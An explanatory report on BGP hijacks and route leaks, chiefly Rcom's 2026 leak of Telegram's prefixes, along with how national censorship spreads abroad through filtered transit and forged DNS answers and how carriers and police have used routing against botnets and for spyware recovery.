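Telegram used the same defence YouTube had tried. Durov said Telegram split the prefix 91.108.56.0/22 into two halves, 91.108.56.0/23 and 91.108.58.0/23, according to The CyberSec Guru's *How a Single Rogue BGP Announcement Took Telegram Offline Across Three Continents* (2026), a blog post that is unreliable on some other points. A router that had both Rcom's /22 and Telegram's /23s used the /23s.

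Telegram had more room than YouTube to respond with more specific routes. YouTube was defending a /24, so it could only regain the advantage with /25s, which most networks rejected as too small. Telegram's /23s were within the usual limit and could spread almost everywhere.

The advantage lasts only until the hijacker announces the same smaller blocks. An owner starting from a /22 can split it into two /23s and then into four /24s, but neither side can usefully go further because most networks ignore routes for smaller blocks. If the hijacker matches each split, each network is again choosing between two equally specific routes, and the result depends on operators' preferences and path lengths.

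A network that uses route origin validation to drop invalid routes discards the hijacker's announcement whatever its size, so the hijacker's route doesn't compete with the legitimate one on that network.

Accounts differ on what Rcom did at 16:14. Madory found that it announced the same smaller address blocks as Telegram, which would have left the two companies' routes tied. The CyberSec Guru claimed that it announced even smaller blocks, which every network that accepted them would have used instead of Telegram's. Madory's account is more trustworthy because he worked from Kentik's routing and traffic data.

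### How 1.6 per cent of observers can mean outages in several countries

Madory published data on the spread of one hijacked prefix, 91.108.4.0/22. Rcom's route for it reached only 1.6 per cent of Kentik's BGP sources. Madory still wrote that the leak disrupted Telegram in many countries, and Durov mentioned users in the United Arab Emirates.

These statements are compatible because the percentage doesn't reflect the size of the networks. If Kentik had 1,000 sources, 1.6 per cent would be 16 networks. If all 16 were small companies, the effect would be slight, but one national carrier among them could cut off a large part of a country, including smaller providers that buy their transit from it.

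The count can also miss networks that lost the service. Rcom's transit provider was FLAG (AS15412), an international carrier. A small internet provider that validated routes but bought all its transit from FLAG would have rejected Rcom's announcement, and FLAG would not have offered it the genuine one. The small provider's users would have lost access to those Telegram addresses, even though the provider might never have reported the false route to a collector.

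Telegram's network structure also made the effects uneven. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*, noted that the company uses five AS numbers, whose prefixes reach the internet through different providers. He expected networks that received the affected prefixes directly from Telegram to be largely unharmed. The 1.6 per cent figure covers one prefix during the first wave, and others may have spread more or less widely.

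The CyberSec Guru gave a very different figure for 91.108.56.0/22. It reported that all 328 of the volunteer networks feeding RIPE's collectors saw both Telegram and Rcom as origins, and called this a full global hijack. This is almost certainly a misreading, because a router normally passes on only the route it uses, so each volunteer network would report one origin for a prefix at a time. More likely, all 328 had some route to the prefix, and at least one of those routes came from Rcom.

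Madory thought the 1.6 per cent was probably due to Telegram's ROAs, and they very likely helped. But Telegram was also announcing 91.108.4.0/22 itself, and as with the earlier leaks of Twitter's and Telegram's prefixes, the data don't show how many networks simply preferred the genuine route.

No one has published a count of the affected users. Durov wrote that there were "millions" outside India, which is possible for a service as large as Telegram, but he didn't publish figures to support this. Madory's description of a "small portion" of traffic has better support but is much less precise.

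### The networks that did not filter

Madory named three networks that could have kept the leak inside India by rejecting invalid routes: FLAG, Bharti Airtel (AS9498) and Tata Communications (AS4755). Hurricane Electric lists the same three as neighbours of Rcom's network (AS18101). FLAG mattered most because it was Rcom's only transit provider and carried the routes to networks abroad. Bhatia also blamed FLAG and Tata, and pointed out that route origin validation (ROV) would have caught the routes easily because Telegram had signed authorisations for its addresses.

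Rcom used to own FLAG, and The CyberSec Guru's post suggested that FLAG's lapse came from configurations that still trusted Rcom after the change of ownership. This is a guess, and a simpler explanation is that FLAG may not have been validating anyone's routes.

FLAG could also have stopped the leak by accepting only the prefixes that Rcom and its customers were entitled to announce, the safeguard that PCCW lacked in 2008.

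At 20:17 UTC Bhatia saw that some of the routes were no longer coming through FLAG. He couldn't tell whether FLAG had begun to filter them or Rcom had stopped announcing them. Some were visible only behind Tata and only within India.

### Sabotage or a mistake?

Durov wrote on X that "the sabotage seems intentional, as Reliance has ignored multiple reports." He suggested that it might be part of a "competitive war", since Meta, which owns Telegram's rival WhatsApp, held part of Reliance. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if Reliance and WhatsApp had lobbied for the Indian ban. He advised network operators to reject Rcom's unauthorised routes.

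Durov had confused Reliance Communications with Jio. AS18101 belongs to Reliance Communications, which has been in insolvency since 2019 and is separate from Jio, according to Free Press Journal's *What is BGP hijacking*. Meta's 9.99 per cent stake, bought for $5.7 billion in 2020, is in Jio, part of Reliance Industries. An unnamed telecoms industry source pointed out the confusion in Deccan Chronicle's *Durov Alleges Reliance-WhatsApp Push to Restrict Telegram in India* (2026) and dismissed the charge as "fake news".

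Jio denied on 17 June that it had been involved in any such incident. Its statement, printed in Business Today's *Reliance Jio denies Telegram founder Pavel Durov's BGP hijacking allegations* (2026), gave its network number as AS55836. The routing data support the denial, because the false routes listed Rcom's number as their origin.

This removes the motive that Durov proposed. The CyberSec Guru defended it by claiming that Rcom and Jio had owners in common, but gave no evidence. Rcom could still have leaked the routes on purpose for some other reason.

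Bhatia argued that the announcement was a "fat finger mistake". Like other carriers, Rcom would have had a list of null routes for its own large blocks, with labels that made its routers announce them. Bhatia thinks an engineer probably copied the format of that list and added Telegram's prefixes, so the routers announced them as if they were Rcom's. He didn't have access to Rcom's configuration, so this is an informed guess, but it relies on a standard practice.

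His stronger argument is that a competent saboteur would have forged Telegram's AS number as the origin, which could have got the routes past the large carriers and exchange points that dropped Rcom's. Rcom instead announced the prefixes under its own number, so every validating network would reject them and everyone would know where they came from.

Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy researcher who had documented the hijack, also blamed incompetence. He told followers that Rcom had probably meant to redirect Telegram traffic within India to comply with the order and had misconfigured its filters. He said he had seen "zero evidence" of intent.

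The best evidence for Durov's side is the second wave of announcements. The CyberSec Guru argued that a misconfiguration doesn't adapt to the victim's countermeasures, so someone at Rcom must have been watching and responding. Madory also took the second wave as a sign of intent, but he concluded only that Rcom deliberately hijacked the routes to block Telegram in India, and probably did not want them to leave the country.

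Madory's reading fits the way routers work. When Telegram announced its smaller address blocks, Rcom's routers would have received these routes from neighbouring networks and used them instead of Rcom's own larger null routes. Rcom's Indian customers could then have reached Telegram again, contrary to the government's order. To block it again, Rcom needed null routes at least as small as Telegram's new ones. An engineer, or a script that regularly looked up Telegram's current prefixes, would have added them only to block Telegram within India. If the original mistake was in the list that controlled what Rcom announced abroad, the new null routes would have leaked in the same way.

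Another of Rcom's announcements is consistent with a general update of the list. Bhatia timed its announcement of 91.105.192.0/23, another Telegram prefix, at 16:14:19, the same minute the second wave began. Neither he nor Madory says whether this prefix was one of Telegram's defensive routes. If it wasn't, Rcom was adding prefixes it had missed in the morning as well as responding to Telegram's move.

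The timing is also consistent with Rcom trying to obey the order, since the press was reporting it more than an hour and a half before Rcom's first false route. Drawing foreign traffic onto its own network would have used up Rcom's capacity without helping it obey the order.

The slow response is harder to excuse. Rcom kept announcing the routes for hours and, if Durov is right, ignored several reports. It may have been indifferent or short of staff. Its engineers may also have misunderstood the reports as complaints about the block within India, which they knew the law required. Some routes began to disappear within two hours of Durov's post, so public pressure may have prompted Rcom to act when private reports had not.

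Rcom could settle the matter by publishing its configuration changes from that day. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public official finding on the cause, and Durov does not appear to have publicly corrected his claim about Meta. In September, Bhatia (2026) complained in *Indian backbones need AS_PATH filters* that the Indian industry is fairly closed about sharing incidents. The path filters he recommended there would not have caught Rcom's announcements, because they had Rcom's own AS number as the origin. ROV would have caught them, and Bhatia has since written that Airtel is about to start dropping invalid routes.

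### Blackhole routes from other Indian networks

Other Indian networks besides Rcom also announced Telegram's addresses. About four days after the leak, while the block was still in force, Bhatia found routes from Tata Teleservices (AS45820) and Lightstorm (AS135709 and AS152144), mostly for IPv6 prefixes.

One route was for 2a0a:f280::/48. All the networks carrying it seemed to be Indian customers or peers of Tata Teleservices, and no large carrier was taking it abroad. Both companies were also originating the larger block containing it, 2a0a:f280::/32. A /32 is a single address in IPv4 but an enormous block in IPv6, whose addresses have 128 bits.

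Bhatia tested configurations in a laboratory to see which could produce such routes. He concluded that the providers had probably blocked Telegram's prefixes with the blackholing configuration they use for their own addresses under attack, which announces the prefixes to neighbouring networks. With an ordinary null route, customers who receive a provider's full list of routes would still have seen the normal path to Telegram, and would have found the block only by tracing where packets stopped.

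Bhatia was "quite sure" of this unless someone had a better explanation. The test is indirect evidence, because it can show that a configuration would produce these routes but not that the two companies used it. If he is right and the routes spread further, ROV might not stop them, because networks that accept blackhole signals usually exempt those signals from the check.

Bhatia considered the effect harmless so far, since the routes were reaching only the providers' customers and small peers. He was concerned about Nepal, where Lightstorm has customers and Telegram was not blocked.

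A Nepali provider might buy transit from Lightstorm and one other carrier. Because Lightstorm claims to be the origin, its path to Telegram contains one AS, while the path through the other carrier contains at least two, the carrier and Telegram. Unless the provider has ranked the other carrier higher, its routers choose Lightstorm's shorter path, and Lightstorm discards the traffic. If Lightstorm announced a smaller block of addresses than Telegram did, the routers would choose Lightstorm regardless of the ranking.

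Bhatia raised this as a possibility and did not report an outage in Nepal. If Lightstorm had used an unannounced null route instead, the Nepali provider would have received Telegram's genuine route from both carriers and might have chosen either. A provider whose only carrier was Lightstorm would have lost access to the blocked addresses either way, even though the null route would not have sent a false route across the border.

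## How do filtered transit and false name lookups carry a block abroad?

A block can cross a border without a false route. A network that filters the traffic it carries for foreign customers blocks those customers too, as Lightstorm could have done in Nepal. A block can also reach foreigners through DNS if their name lookups cross a network that forges the answers.

### Indian filtering in Oman

In June 2012, people in Oman who tried to open certain Bollywood music sites got a notice that mentioned the Department of Telecommunications, which is an Indian government body, not Oman's regulator. *Routing Gone Wild* (2012), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, documented the problem.

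The researchers ran several hundred web addresses through public relays on the Omantel carrier's network and asked Omantel customers to check the blocked ones by hand. Some of the addresses came from earlier tests in India, and others from a list that the hacker group Anonymous India said it had taken from the Indian provider Reliance. The Indian notice appeared for 41 addresses, none of which produced it when tested from Toronto.

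A trace of the route to mastmag.com, one of the sites, showed packets going from Oman through Bharti Airtel in India to a host in the United States. Citizen Lab described Airtel and Omantel as peers, but a network that carries another's traffic to a third country is in effect its transit provider. The blocked content also fitted India better than Oman. Omantel normally blocked pornography, criticism of religion and tools for evading censorship, and showed its own notice when it did. The sites with the Indian notice mostly offered Indian and Pakistani music and films.

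All 41 addresses were blocked up to 24 June, none on 25 June, and many again on 28 June. The pause may have been a response to an Indian court's ruling on 22 June that providers must block individual pages with pirated films instead of whole sites. Alternatively, Omantel's traffic may have taken a different path for a few days. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations, but the notice and the trace leave little doubt that the filter was in India.

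Omantel's customers were subject to an Indian order as well as Oman's own censorship, and they had no practical way to appeal. The Indian order could have cut them off from material that was legal in Oman, or even produced there.

Researchers had found similar cases before. In 2009 some sites were unreachable in Kyrgyzstan because KyrgyzTelecom bought its connection from Kazakhstan's state provider, which blocked them. In 2004 one Uzbek provider's blocks closely matched China's, and there was evidence that the provider was a customer of China Telecom.

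### Russian block pages on foreign traffic

In *Towards a Comprehensive Understanding of Russian Transit Censorship*, Ortwein, Bock and Levin (2023) looked for this effect on a larger scale. They sent web requests for facebook.com, which Russia blocks, to every address registered in 18 countries around Russia. A web server normally sends a page only after an exchange of opening packets. The researchers skipped part of that exchange, so any page they received probably came from filtering equipment along the route. They compared the replies with known Russian block pages, then repeated some requests while limiting how many routers the packets could cross, to find which network had replied.

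At least seven Russian ASes returned block pages for addresses in nine countries: Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Lithuania, South Korea, Tajikistan and Ukraine. Vimpelcom's network affected eight of the nine countries, but fewer than 1,000 addresses in each. Two smaller networks did most of the blocking. Miranda-Media affected about 16,000 addresses in Ukraine, and a network registered to Artem Zubkov affected over 7,000 in Georgia.

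Ortwein and colleagues linked the Ukrainian results to Russia's rerouting of Ukrainian internet traffic through its own networks. The New York Times report they cited covered occupied territory, where Russia probably wanted its filter to apply, so much of the Ukrainian total may not be accidental.

The results also depend on where the test starts. A machine in the United States detected blocking in all nine countries, while machines in Sydney and Tokyo detected it only in Georgia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The tests show how traffic from abroad to an address in Lithuania, for example, is blocked, which may differ from how traffic leaving Lithuania is blocked. The total is probably too low, because the tests used only three starting points and counted only block pages, not connections that failed silently.

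Lipphardt, Tashiro and Fontugne (2025), in *1-800-Censorship*, used tests that OONI volunteers ran from their own connections in February 2025. They took popular web pages that the seven Russian networks almost always blocked, and looked for block pages in networks abroad that connected to those seven. To exclude national censorship, they removed pages that other networks in the same country also blocked. They listed 20 suspected cases, in countries including the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Egypt.

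This evidence is weaker because a block page in a foreign network might not be Russian. The list includes Pakistan Telecom, which has its own blocks to enforce and might have blocked pages that other Pakistani providers did not. Lipphardt and colleagues called their results preliminary.

### How a forged answer reached Chile

Forged answers to name lookups can block a site even for users whose traffic to it would never pass through the censoring country. The best-known case involved a root name server, one of the servers at the top of the DNS hierarchy.

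A user's computer normally leaves name lookups to a resolver, a DNS server that finds the address on its behalf. If the resolver has no information about a name such as www.facebook.com, it queries a root server. The root server refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to Facebook's. The resolver caches (stores) the responses, so it rarely has to query a root server.

There are 13 root server identities, lettered A to M, and most are groups of machines around the world that share an address. Their operators announce the same prefix from many places, a technique called anycast, and BGP routes each query to one of the machines. In 2010 the Swedish organisation Netnod ran the I-root this way, with a copy in Beijing hosted by CNNIC, the Chinese internet registry.

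On 24 March 2010 Vergara Ereche (2010), in *Odd behaviour on one node in I root-server (facebook, youtube & twitter)*, told other DNS operators that the I-root was sometimes returning false addresses. He worked for NIC Chile, which runs the .cl domain, and had confirmed the problem at three places in Chile and one in California. The sequence was:

1. A resolver in Chile had no stored record for Facebook or for the .com servers, so it sent the full name, www.facebook.com, to the I-root.
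2. BGP took the query to the copy in Beijing. As NIC Chile's *Anomalous behavior of the DNS on March 24th, 2010* (2010) explained, a server in China can be the nearest one in routing terms.
3. Filtering equipment on the path recognised the name and sent back a forged reply, with the root server's address as the sender.
4. The forged reply arrived before the real one, and the resolver accepted it. In Vergara Ereche's example it gave Facebook's address as 8.7.198.45.
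5. The resolver stored the false address for as long as the forged reply specified, which was 86,400 seconds, or one day. Everyone who used that resolver could get the same wrong answer until then.

This required an unlikely combination of events. CircleID's *Accidentally Importing Censorship* (2010) pointed out that resolvers keep the .com records for 48 hours. The first query after those records expired had to be for a site that China blocked, the resolver had to pick the I-root from the 13 root servers, and its route to that server had to lead to Beijing.

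Netnod found no sign of tampering on the Beijing machine. Roy Arends (2010), replying to Vergara Ereche, had evidence that the answers were being forged in the network. He had sent queries for certain names to whole ranges of Chinese addresses and got false answers even from addresses with no DNS server. When he queried a real server, the false answers arrived before the true one.

CircleID's article, by an executive at Renesys, said that a route meant for China had leaked on 3 March, but Lindqvist (2010), in *Please report any issues with i.root-servers.net*, wrote that the Beijing copy had always been reachable from abroad. As Netnod's chief executive, Lindqvist was in a better position to know what Netnod intended, so the route was probably genuine and in its proper place, and route origin validation (ROV) would have accepted it. Lindqvist had made the same point about certificates for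 routes in an earlier message.

Netnod withdrew the Beijing route on 25 March and later restored it. The Chinese networks told Netnod that the false answers had been a mistake, but Lindqvist didn't know how it had happened. In June, a talk by Madory, Popescu and Zmijewski (2010), also called *Accidentally Importing Censorship*, compared queries to the Beijing server from China and the United States. The machine in China got false addresses for Facebook, while the one in the United States got the correct referral. Foreign queries can evidently pass through China without a forged reply, although the comparison doesn't show whether they passed through the filter or took a path around it.

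### How common is the damage?

Two years later, researchers tested resolvers around the world for *The Collateral Damage of Internet Censorship by DNS Injection*. To protect themselves, they published it under names from the film *The Matrix*, including Sparks and Neo.

The researchers first looked for the filters. From a server in the United States, they sent lookups for ten well-known sites to 14 million addresses, one in each /24. They had checked that none of these addresses ran a DNS server, so any answer was probably forged. Lookups to 388,988 addresses drew answers, and 99.8 per cent of those addresses were in China. The researchers then sent lookups that expired after a set number of routers, and traced the forgeries to 39 Chinese ASes.

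Next they tested 43,842 resolvers that accepted queries from anyone, in 173 countries and territories. They queried each one for names such as www.facebook.com followed by a random ending. No such ending exists, so the resolver had to query a root server, which should have returned an error. An address in the reply meant that someone had forged the reply on the way. To test the path to the servers for a real ending such as .de, they added that ending after the random text. This worked because the Chinese filters reacted to "www.facebook.com" anywhere in a name.

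They found that 26.41 per cent of the resolvers, in 109 countries and territories, could receive forged answers. The table shows some of them.

| Location | Affected resolvers | Share of those tested there |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 157 | 88.2% |
| Malaysia | 163 | 85.3% |
| South Korea | 198 | 79.2% |
| Hong Kong | 403 | 74.6% |
| Taiwan | 1,146 | 66.1% |
| India | 250 | 60.1% |
| Japan | 1,437 | 29.4% |
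| United States | 3,032 | 24.2% |
| Germany | 470 | 20.0% |

Only one resolver had a problem with queries on their way to the root servers. Almost all the rest got forged answers to queries on their way to the servers for 16 domain endings outside China, especially Germany's .de and South Korea's .kr. For example, an American looking up www.epochtimes.de could get a false address because the query to Germany went through China, even though web traffic to the site did not.

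Users lost a site only if China blocked its name and the lookup crossed a Chinese network. The 26 per cent figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the world's users lost Facebook, because .com was not among the 16 endings. Resolvers that answer strangers may also have different connections from the ones most people use.

The effect has continued. Citizen Lab's *GFWatch* (2021) found 77,000 domains censored by China whose forged records had reached popular public resolvers, including Google's and Cloudflare's, which people often use to escape a DNS block at home. *Measurement of Globally Visible DNS Injection* found that Iran also forged answers to queries sent into its networks from abroad.

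In November 2021 the Chilean problem recurred in Mexico, where users got false addresses for WhatsApp. *Intercept and Inject* (Nosyk, Lone and colleagues, 2023) describes how their lookups reached a copy of the K-root in Guangzhou. This time there was a real route leak, because RIPE NCC, which operates the K-root, had meant that copy only for networks in China. Records from RIPE Atlas, a network of volunteers' test devices, showed that 32 ASes in 15 countries had reached the Guangzhou server at least once in the two months before anyone reported the leak.

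Nosyk and colleagues then sent lookups to all 13 root servers from 14,335 of these devices for nine months in 2022. About 7 per cent of the devices, in 66 countries, got at least one answer that no root server would have given. Foreign censorship did not cause most of these answers. The address was correct in about half of the false replies that gave an IPv4 address for Facebook, and in nine-tenths of those for Google, so some intermediary had apparently just answered on the root server's behalf. Only 12 devices outside mainland China reached the Guangzhou server, 11 of them over IPv6. The study covered only root servers, so it doesn't update the 2012 figures for .de and .kr.

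### The root-server hijack of June 2025

On 20 June 2025 the Kazakh provider TNS-Plus (AS35168) announced routes for eight prefixes belonging to the A, B, C, F, G, H, J and M root servers. Uzbektelekom (AS28910), a peer in Uzbekistan, accepted the routes, and some lookups in the region went to unauthorised servers from 19:40 to 21:10, according to the root operators' account, *June 2025 Route Hijack of Root Server Address Prefixes* (2025).

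The operators believe this was the first documented BGP hijack of root-server prefixes. The routes themselves were false, whereas in Chile and Mexico queries had followed genuine routes to genuine servers and passed through a filter on the way. Three of the eight prefixes had ROAs, but Uzbektelekom apparently did not use ROV. The operators attributed the limited spread to other networks' policies and to how routers normally choose between routes.

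No cause has been established. The operators asked both companies to explain the event, but neither had done so when the operators published their account. TNS-Plus might have been running private copies of the root servers for its own customers and accidentally leaked the routes, or someone might have wanted to monitor or alter lookups. No public evidence favors either explanation. No known blocking order led to the event, so it should not be counted as a leaked block.

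### What signed name records can prevent

DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let DNS operators sign their records. Operators at each level also sign a record identifying the keys of the level below, so a resolver that trusts the root's key can check each link from the root to the answer. If a record should have a signature and the signature is missing or wrong, the resolver rejects it.

In 2010, *Well Lookee Here If It Isn't a Use Case*, a post by the DNS company Infoblox, predicted that signing the root that July would solve the Beijing problem, because resolvers would discard the false Facebook address for lacking the root's signature. Nosyk and colleagues point out that the site's own domain has to be signed too, and the domains affected in Mexico were not. A resolver that receives an unsigned address for whatsapp.net checks whether the .net servers list a key for that domain. If they don't,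 the resolver has no reason to expect a signature and can accept the forgery.

Rejecting a false answer also doesn't produce the true one. Infoblox noted that resolvers in 2010 did not try another root server when a check failed, so the user would have got an error instead of a wrong address. Sparks and colleagues suggested that a resolver could ignore the forgery and wait for the signed reply. This works only if the censor lets the signed reply through.

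DNSSEC does not affect where queries go. During the 2025 hijack it could have exposed altered root records, but an unauthorised server could still have logged the queries, left them unanswered or returned an exact copy of the signed root records.

Resolvers can also avoid triggering a filter on the way to the root server by asking that server only about .net, not whatsapp.net. They still have to send the full name to a server further down the DNS hierarchy, and a censor on that path can forge the answer.

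### Duration, visibility and repair

A leaked block usually lasts only hours, because it suddenly breaks a popular service and draws foreign traffic onto the blocking network's links. Filtered transit has neither effect, so it can last as long as the customer keeps sending traffic over the same route. Forged lookups are intermittent, but their effects can linger because a resolver may keep a false address for a day after its queries stop crossing the filter.

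Filtered transit and false name lookups are also harder to detect than hijacked routes. In the 2025 hijack, a monitoring tool at Verisign, which runs two of the root servers, raised an alarm within two minutes because the routes had the wrong origin. In 2010 the routes were genuine, and engineers at the Chilean provider VTR had been seeing false answers for at least a couple of days before they contacted NIC Chile. Route archives don't record what happens to packets, so finding a filter requires tests from the affected networks.

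The blocked site can do the least. YouTube and Telegram won back some traffic from leaked blocks by announcing smaller prefixes, but this does not work against a filter on a genuine route. The operator of a DNS server can withdraw a copy that sits behind a filter, as Netnod did in Beijing. A customer abroad whose transit is filtered has to persuade its provider to exempt foreign traffic or find another path, which may cost more or not exist.

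## What happened when carriers and police used routing against criminal networks?

The blocks described so far harmed foreign users by accident. Carriers and police have also used routing deliberately, mostly against the servers that control botnets. A botnet is a group of infected computers or household gadgets that one operator controls and may use to send spam or to flood a target with traffic, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

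Within its own network, a carrier can discard traffic bound for a control server. Transit providers can disconnect the whole company that hosts the server. A network can also hijack addresses, sometimes at the request of the police, to capture or stop their traffic.

### Level 3 against SSHPsychos

In June 2014 a group that Cisco Talos called SSHPsychos began trying to log in to servers across the internet through SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins. It tried more than 300,000 passwords for the administrator's account. If one worked, the group installed software that added the server to a DDoS botnet. *It Takes a Village* (Black Lotus Labs, 2015), the US carrier Level 3's account, reported that the group at times produced more than 35 per cent of the internet's SSH traffic, an estimate based on data from Level 3's own network.

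The attempts came from a block of 512 addresses, 103.41.124.0/23. Level 3 found no legitimate traffic to or from the block and began notifying other providers that it planned to act. On 30 March 2015, before Level 3 had acted, the attempts from that block almost stopped and others began from a different /23. The group may have heard about the plan, although Talos doesn't suggest this. On 7 April Level 3 began discarding the attackers' traffic across its global network.

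Unlike a provider that answers a blackhole signal, Level 3 acted against the holder of the addresses. The company said the measure stopped all traffic to the attackers from getting through its network. A login needs packets in both directions, so an attempt failed if the victim's replies crossed Level 3's network, but could still succeed if the replies went through another carrier.

Neither company published a count of login attempts after 7 April or a list of the countries affected, so the size of the effect is unknown. Talos hoped to slow the group "if only for a short period" and asked other networks to drop the routes too.

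Some network operators criticized the takedown by Level 3 and Cisco. On 9 April, Khosla (2015), in *Cisco/Level3 takedown*, told the North American operators' mailing list that the two address blocks now appeared in the routing table as smaller ones. He thought Level 3 and Cisco should have worked with all providers. Mikulasik (2015), in *Cisco/Level3 takedown*, called the takedown "pretty ineffective" because the group had already moved once and would probably move again.

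Another subscriber to the NANOG mailing list asked what gave the two companies the authority to "hijack" someone else's addresses, and why they hadn't gone to the police. He seems to have believed that Level 3 was announcing the address blocks itself. Level 3 said it had only dropped traffic inside its own network, which is not a hijack. His question about the police was fair, since a US company was announcing the second block.

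No one reported losing innocent traffic, but the published evidence is better for the first block than for the second. For the second, Talos said only that more than 99 per cent of the traffic was SSH as soon as the block became active.

### Lumen against Aisuru and Kimwolf

Level 3 later became part of Lumen, which now takes this kind of action routinely. In its annual threat report, Lumen (2026) counted about 5,000 control servers it disrupted in 2025, including both those it blocked and those it reported to others. Its campaign against Aisuru and an offshoot, Kimwolf, is unusually well documented.

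The Aisuru botnet appeared in late 2024. Kimwolf split from it in 2025 and spread mainly through cheap Android TV boxes, which it reached through services that rent out home internet connections. Chris Formosa of Lumen told CyberScoop that no other botnet had been able to reach these devices. The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 2 million infections. Kimwolf's largest attacks approached 30 terabits per second, while the record not long before had been 1 terabit per second.

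Lumen targeted the control servers. Blocking the infected devices would have cut off innocent households whose TV boxes were infected, and it would not have worked for long. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* found that 74 per cent of the attacking addresses were active for two days or less.

Lumen null-routed more than 550 control servers in the four months from early October 2025, or four to five a day. (Elsewhere, its report gives about 550 for 2025 alone, which would mean a faster rate.) The operators usually had replacements running within hours, and sometimes within minutes. After one null route in October, a control server reappeared at another address of the same hosting company. Kimwolf had grown to 800,000 infected devices by mid-October, and Lumen's chart shows the number repeatedly falling and growing again.

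These figures can't show how large the botnet would have become if Lumen had done nothing. The null routes evidently annoyed the operators, who put abuse aimed at Lumen into the data of one of their floods (Paganini, 2026, *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*).

They also looked for a control system that carriers couldn't block. On 3 February 2026, according to journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2026), they tried to connect 700,000 infected devices to I2P, a volunteer-run anonymity network. I2P's founder put its normal size at 15,000 to 20,000 devices. Many users could no longer connect, and a week later the network was still at about half its usual capacity. The operators, not Lumen, caused this damage, but they were trying to escape takedowns.

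Several other events in 2026 weakened Kimwolf, so the null routes can't take all the credit for its decline.

| Date | Event | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | The security firm Synthient publishes the flaw that let Kimwolf spread | Growth slows somewhat |
| Early February | The operators make a technical mistake | Kimwolf loses more than 600,000 devices |
| 19 March | US authorities seize domains and servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets | The four had infected more than 3 million devices in all |
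| 20 May | Canadian police arrest Kimwolf's alleged operator | Charges in Canada and the US |

The March seizure had court approval, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Canadian and German police acted against the suspected operators at the same time. The department thanked Lumen and more than 20 other organisations for their help. Krebs on Security's *DDoS-for-Hire* (2026) reported the arrest in May.

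Lumen describes Kimwolf as no longer active. But Krebs on Security reported in March that other botnets had copied its way of spreading and were competing for the same devices.

Counts of very large attacks don't clearly show what worked. Cloudflare (2026) stopped 935 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the first half of the year. Its third-quarter figures put 805 of these in the second quarter, leaving 130 for the first. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare (2026) linked to the police action, but the police had acted in March, just before the number rose sixfold. Cloudflare also noticed a shift towards attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers, so the size of one botnet may have little effect on these totals.

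### The disconnection of McColo

McColo was a hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. Its customers ran botnet controllers and fake pharmacies and hosted child sexual abuse images, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009). Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, complained in *Another one bytes the dust* that it and others had warned about McColo for several years while the company stayed online.

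In November 2008 Krebs, then writing for the Washington Post, asked McColo's two transit providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, about the company. Miller (2008) reported in *Providers Unplug Web Host, Spam Plummets* that both disconnected it after his inquiries. The providers made the decision themselves, and the published accounts mention no court order.

McColo had no other connection, so it disappeared from the whole internet, whereas Level 3's null routes affected only traffic that crossed Level 3. The security company IronPort told Computerworld that the connection closed at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 11 November (*Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*, 2008). Spamhaus dated the cut-off to the Wednesday, but Clayton placed it late on Tuesday evening, British time, which matches IronPort's record.

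Six large botnets lost contact with their controllers, and spam fell immediately worldwide. IronPort measured a drop of more than 40 per cent and Spamhaus one of about 60 per cent, while other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus attributed the low estimates to the point at which people measured. Many mail systems reject messages from known infected machines before counting them, so their totals had never included most of the spam that disappeared.

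Clayton had data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One of its filters rejected mail to addresses that didn't exist. On some days before the disconnection it turned away 900,000 messages, and afterwards it turned away about 50,000 a day. The provider's total spam fell much less.

Legitimate mail held steady at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so that provider's customers apparently lost little or none of it because of the disconnection. The mail figures don't show whether McColo had lawful customers who lost their websites, and none of these accounts includes a count of such customers.

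On Saturday 15 November McColo got back online for a few hours through another carrier, Telia, and its botnets resumed sending spam until Telia cut the connection. Clayton's figures were still low on 24 November, nearly two weeks after the disconnection, but he described the overall reduction as temporary. By then the criminals were moving their control servers to other hosts, some in Russia. Many of those servers had already moved from Atrivo, another US host that had gone offline earlier that autumn.

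Spamhaus expected the criminals to infect many new computers to replace those that could only contact addresses at McColo. It also assumed that the disconnection had disrupted police investigations. This is plausible because Krebs on Security (2015) later named McColo and Atrivo as hosts that police had left alone so that they could gather evidence.

In *McColo*, Evron (2008) also expected the spam to return. He told other operators that the "moral victory" was seeing networks refuse to keep bad customers.

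### The hijack for the Carabinieri

In 2013 an Italian police unit used a hijack to regain control of its own spyware. The unit, ROS, investigates terrorism and organised crime for the Carabinieri, Italy's military police. It had infected suspects' devices with software from the Italian company Hacking Team. The devices reported to a server that ROS rented from Santrex, a hosting company popular with spammers.

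On 3 July 2013 Santrex's prefix 46.166.163.0/24 went offline permanently, and ROS lost contact with the devices. On 14 August the Carabinieri asked an Italian company to announce the prefix "at least at a national level", according to a leaked email that d'Itri translated in *State-encouraged BGP hijacking*. *How Hacking Team Helped Italian Special Operations Group with BGP Routing Hijack* (Toonk and Mahjoub, 2015) identified the company as the hosting provider Aruba (AS31034) and checked the emails against routing archives. Aruba announced the prefix from 07:32 UTC on 16 August to 13:35 on 22 August.

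Santrex no longer announced these addresses, so no other route competed with Aruba's. ROS and Hacking Team set up a new server at the old address, and the infected devices could contact it from any network that had accepted Aruba's route. Fastweb, a large Italian provider, accepted the route early, but Telecom Italia at first did not. By 20 August ROS had regained contact with three of its four targets.

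The route also spread beyond Italy. In *Hacking Team and a case of BGP hijacking*, d'Itri found that Hurricane Electric had accepted it at an exchange in Milan, and inferred that the hijack involved networks all over the world. The Carabinieri's wording set no upper limit on how far the route should spread.

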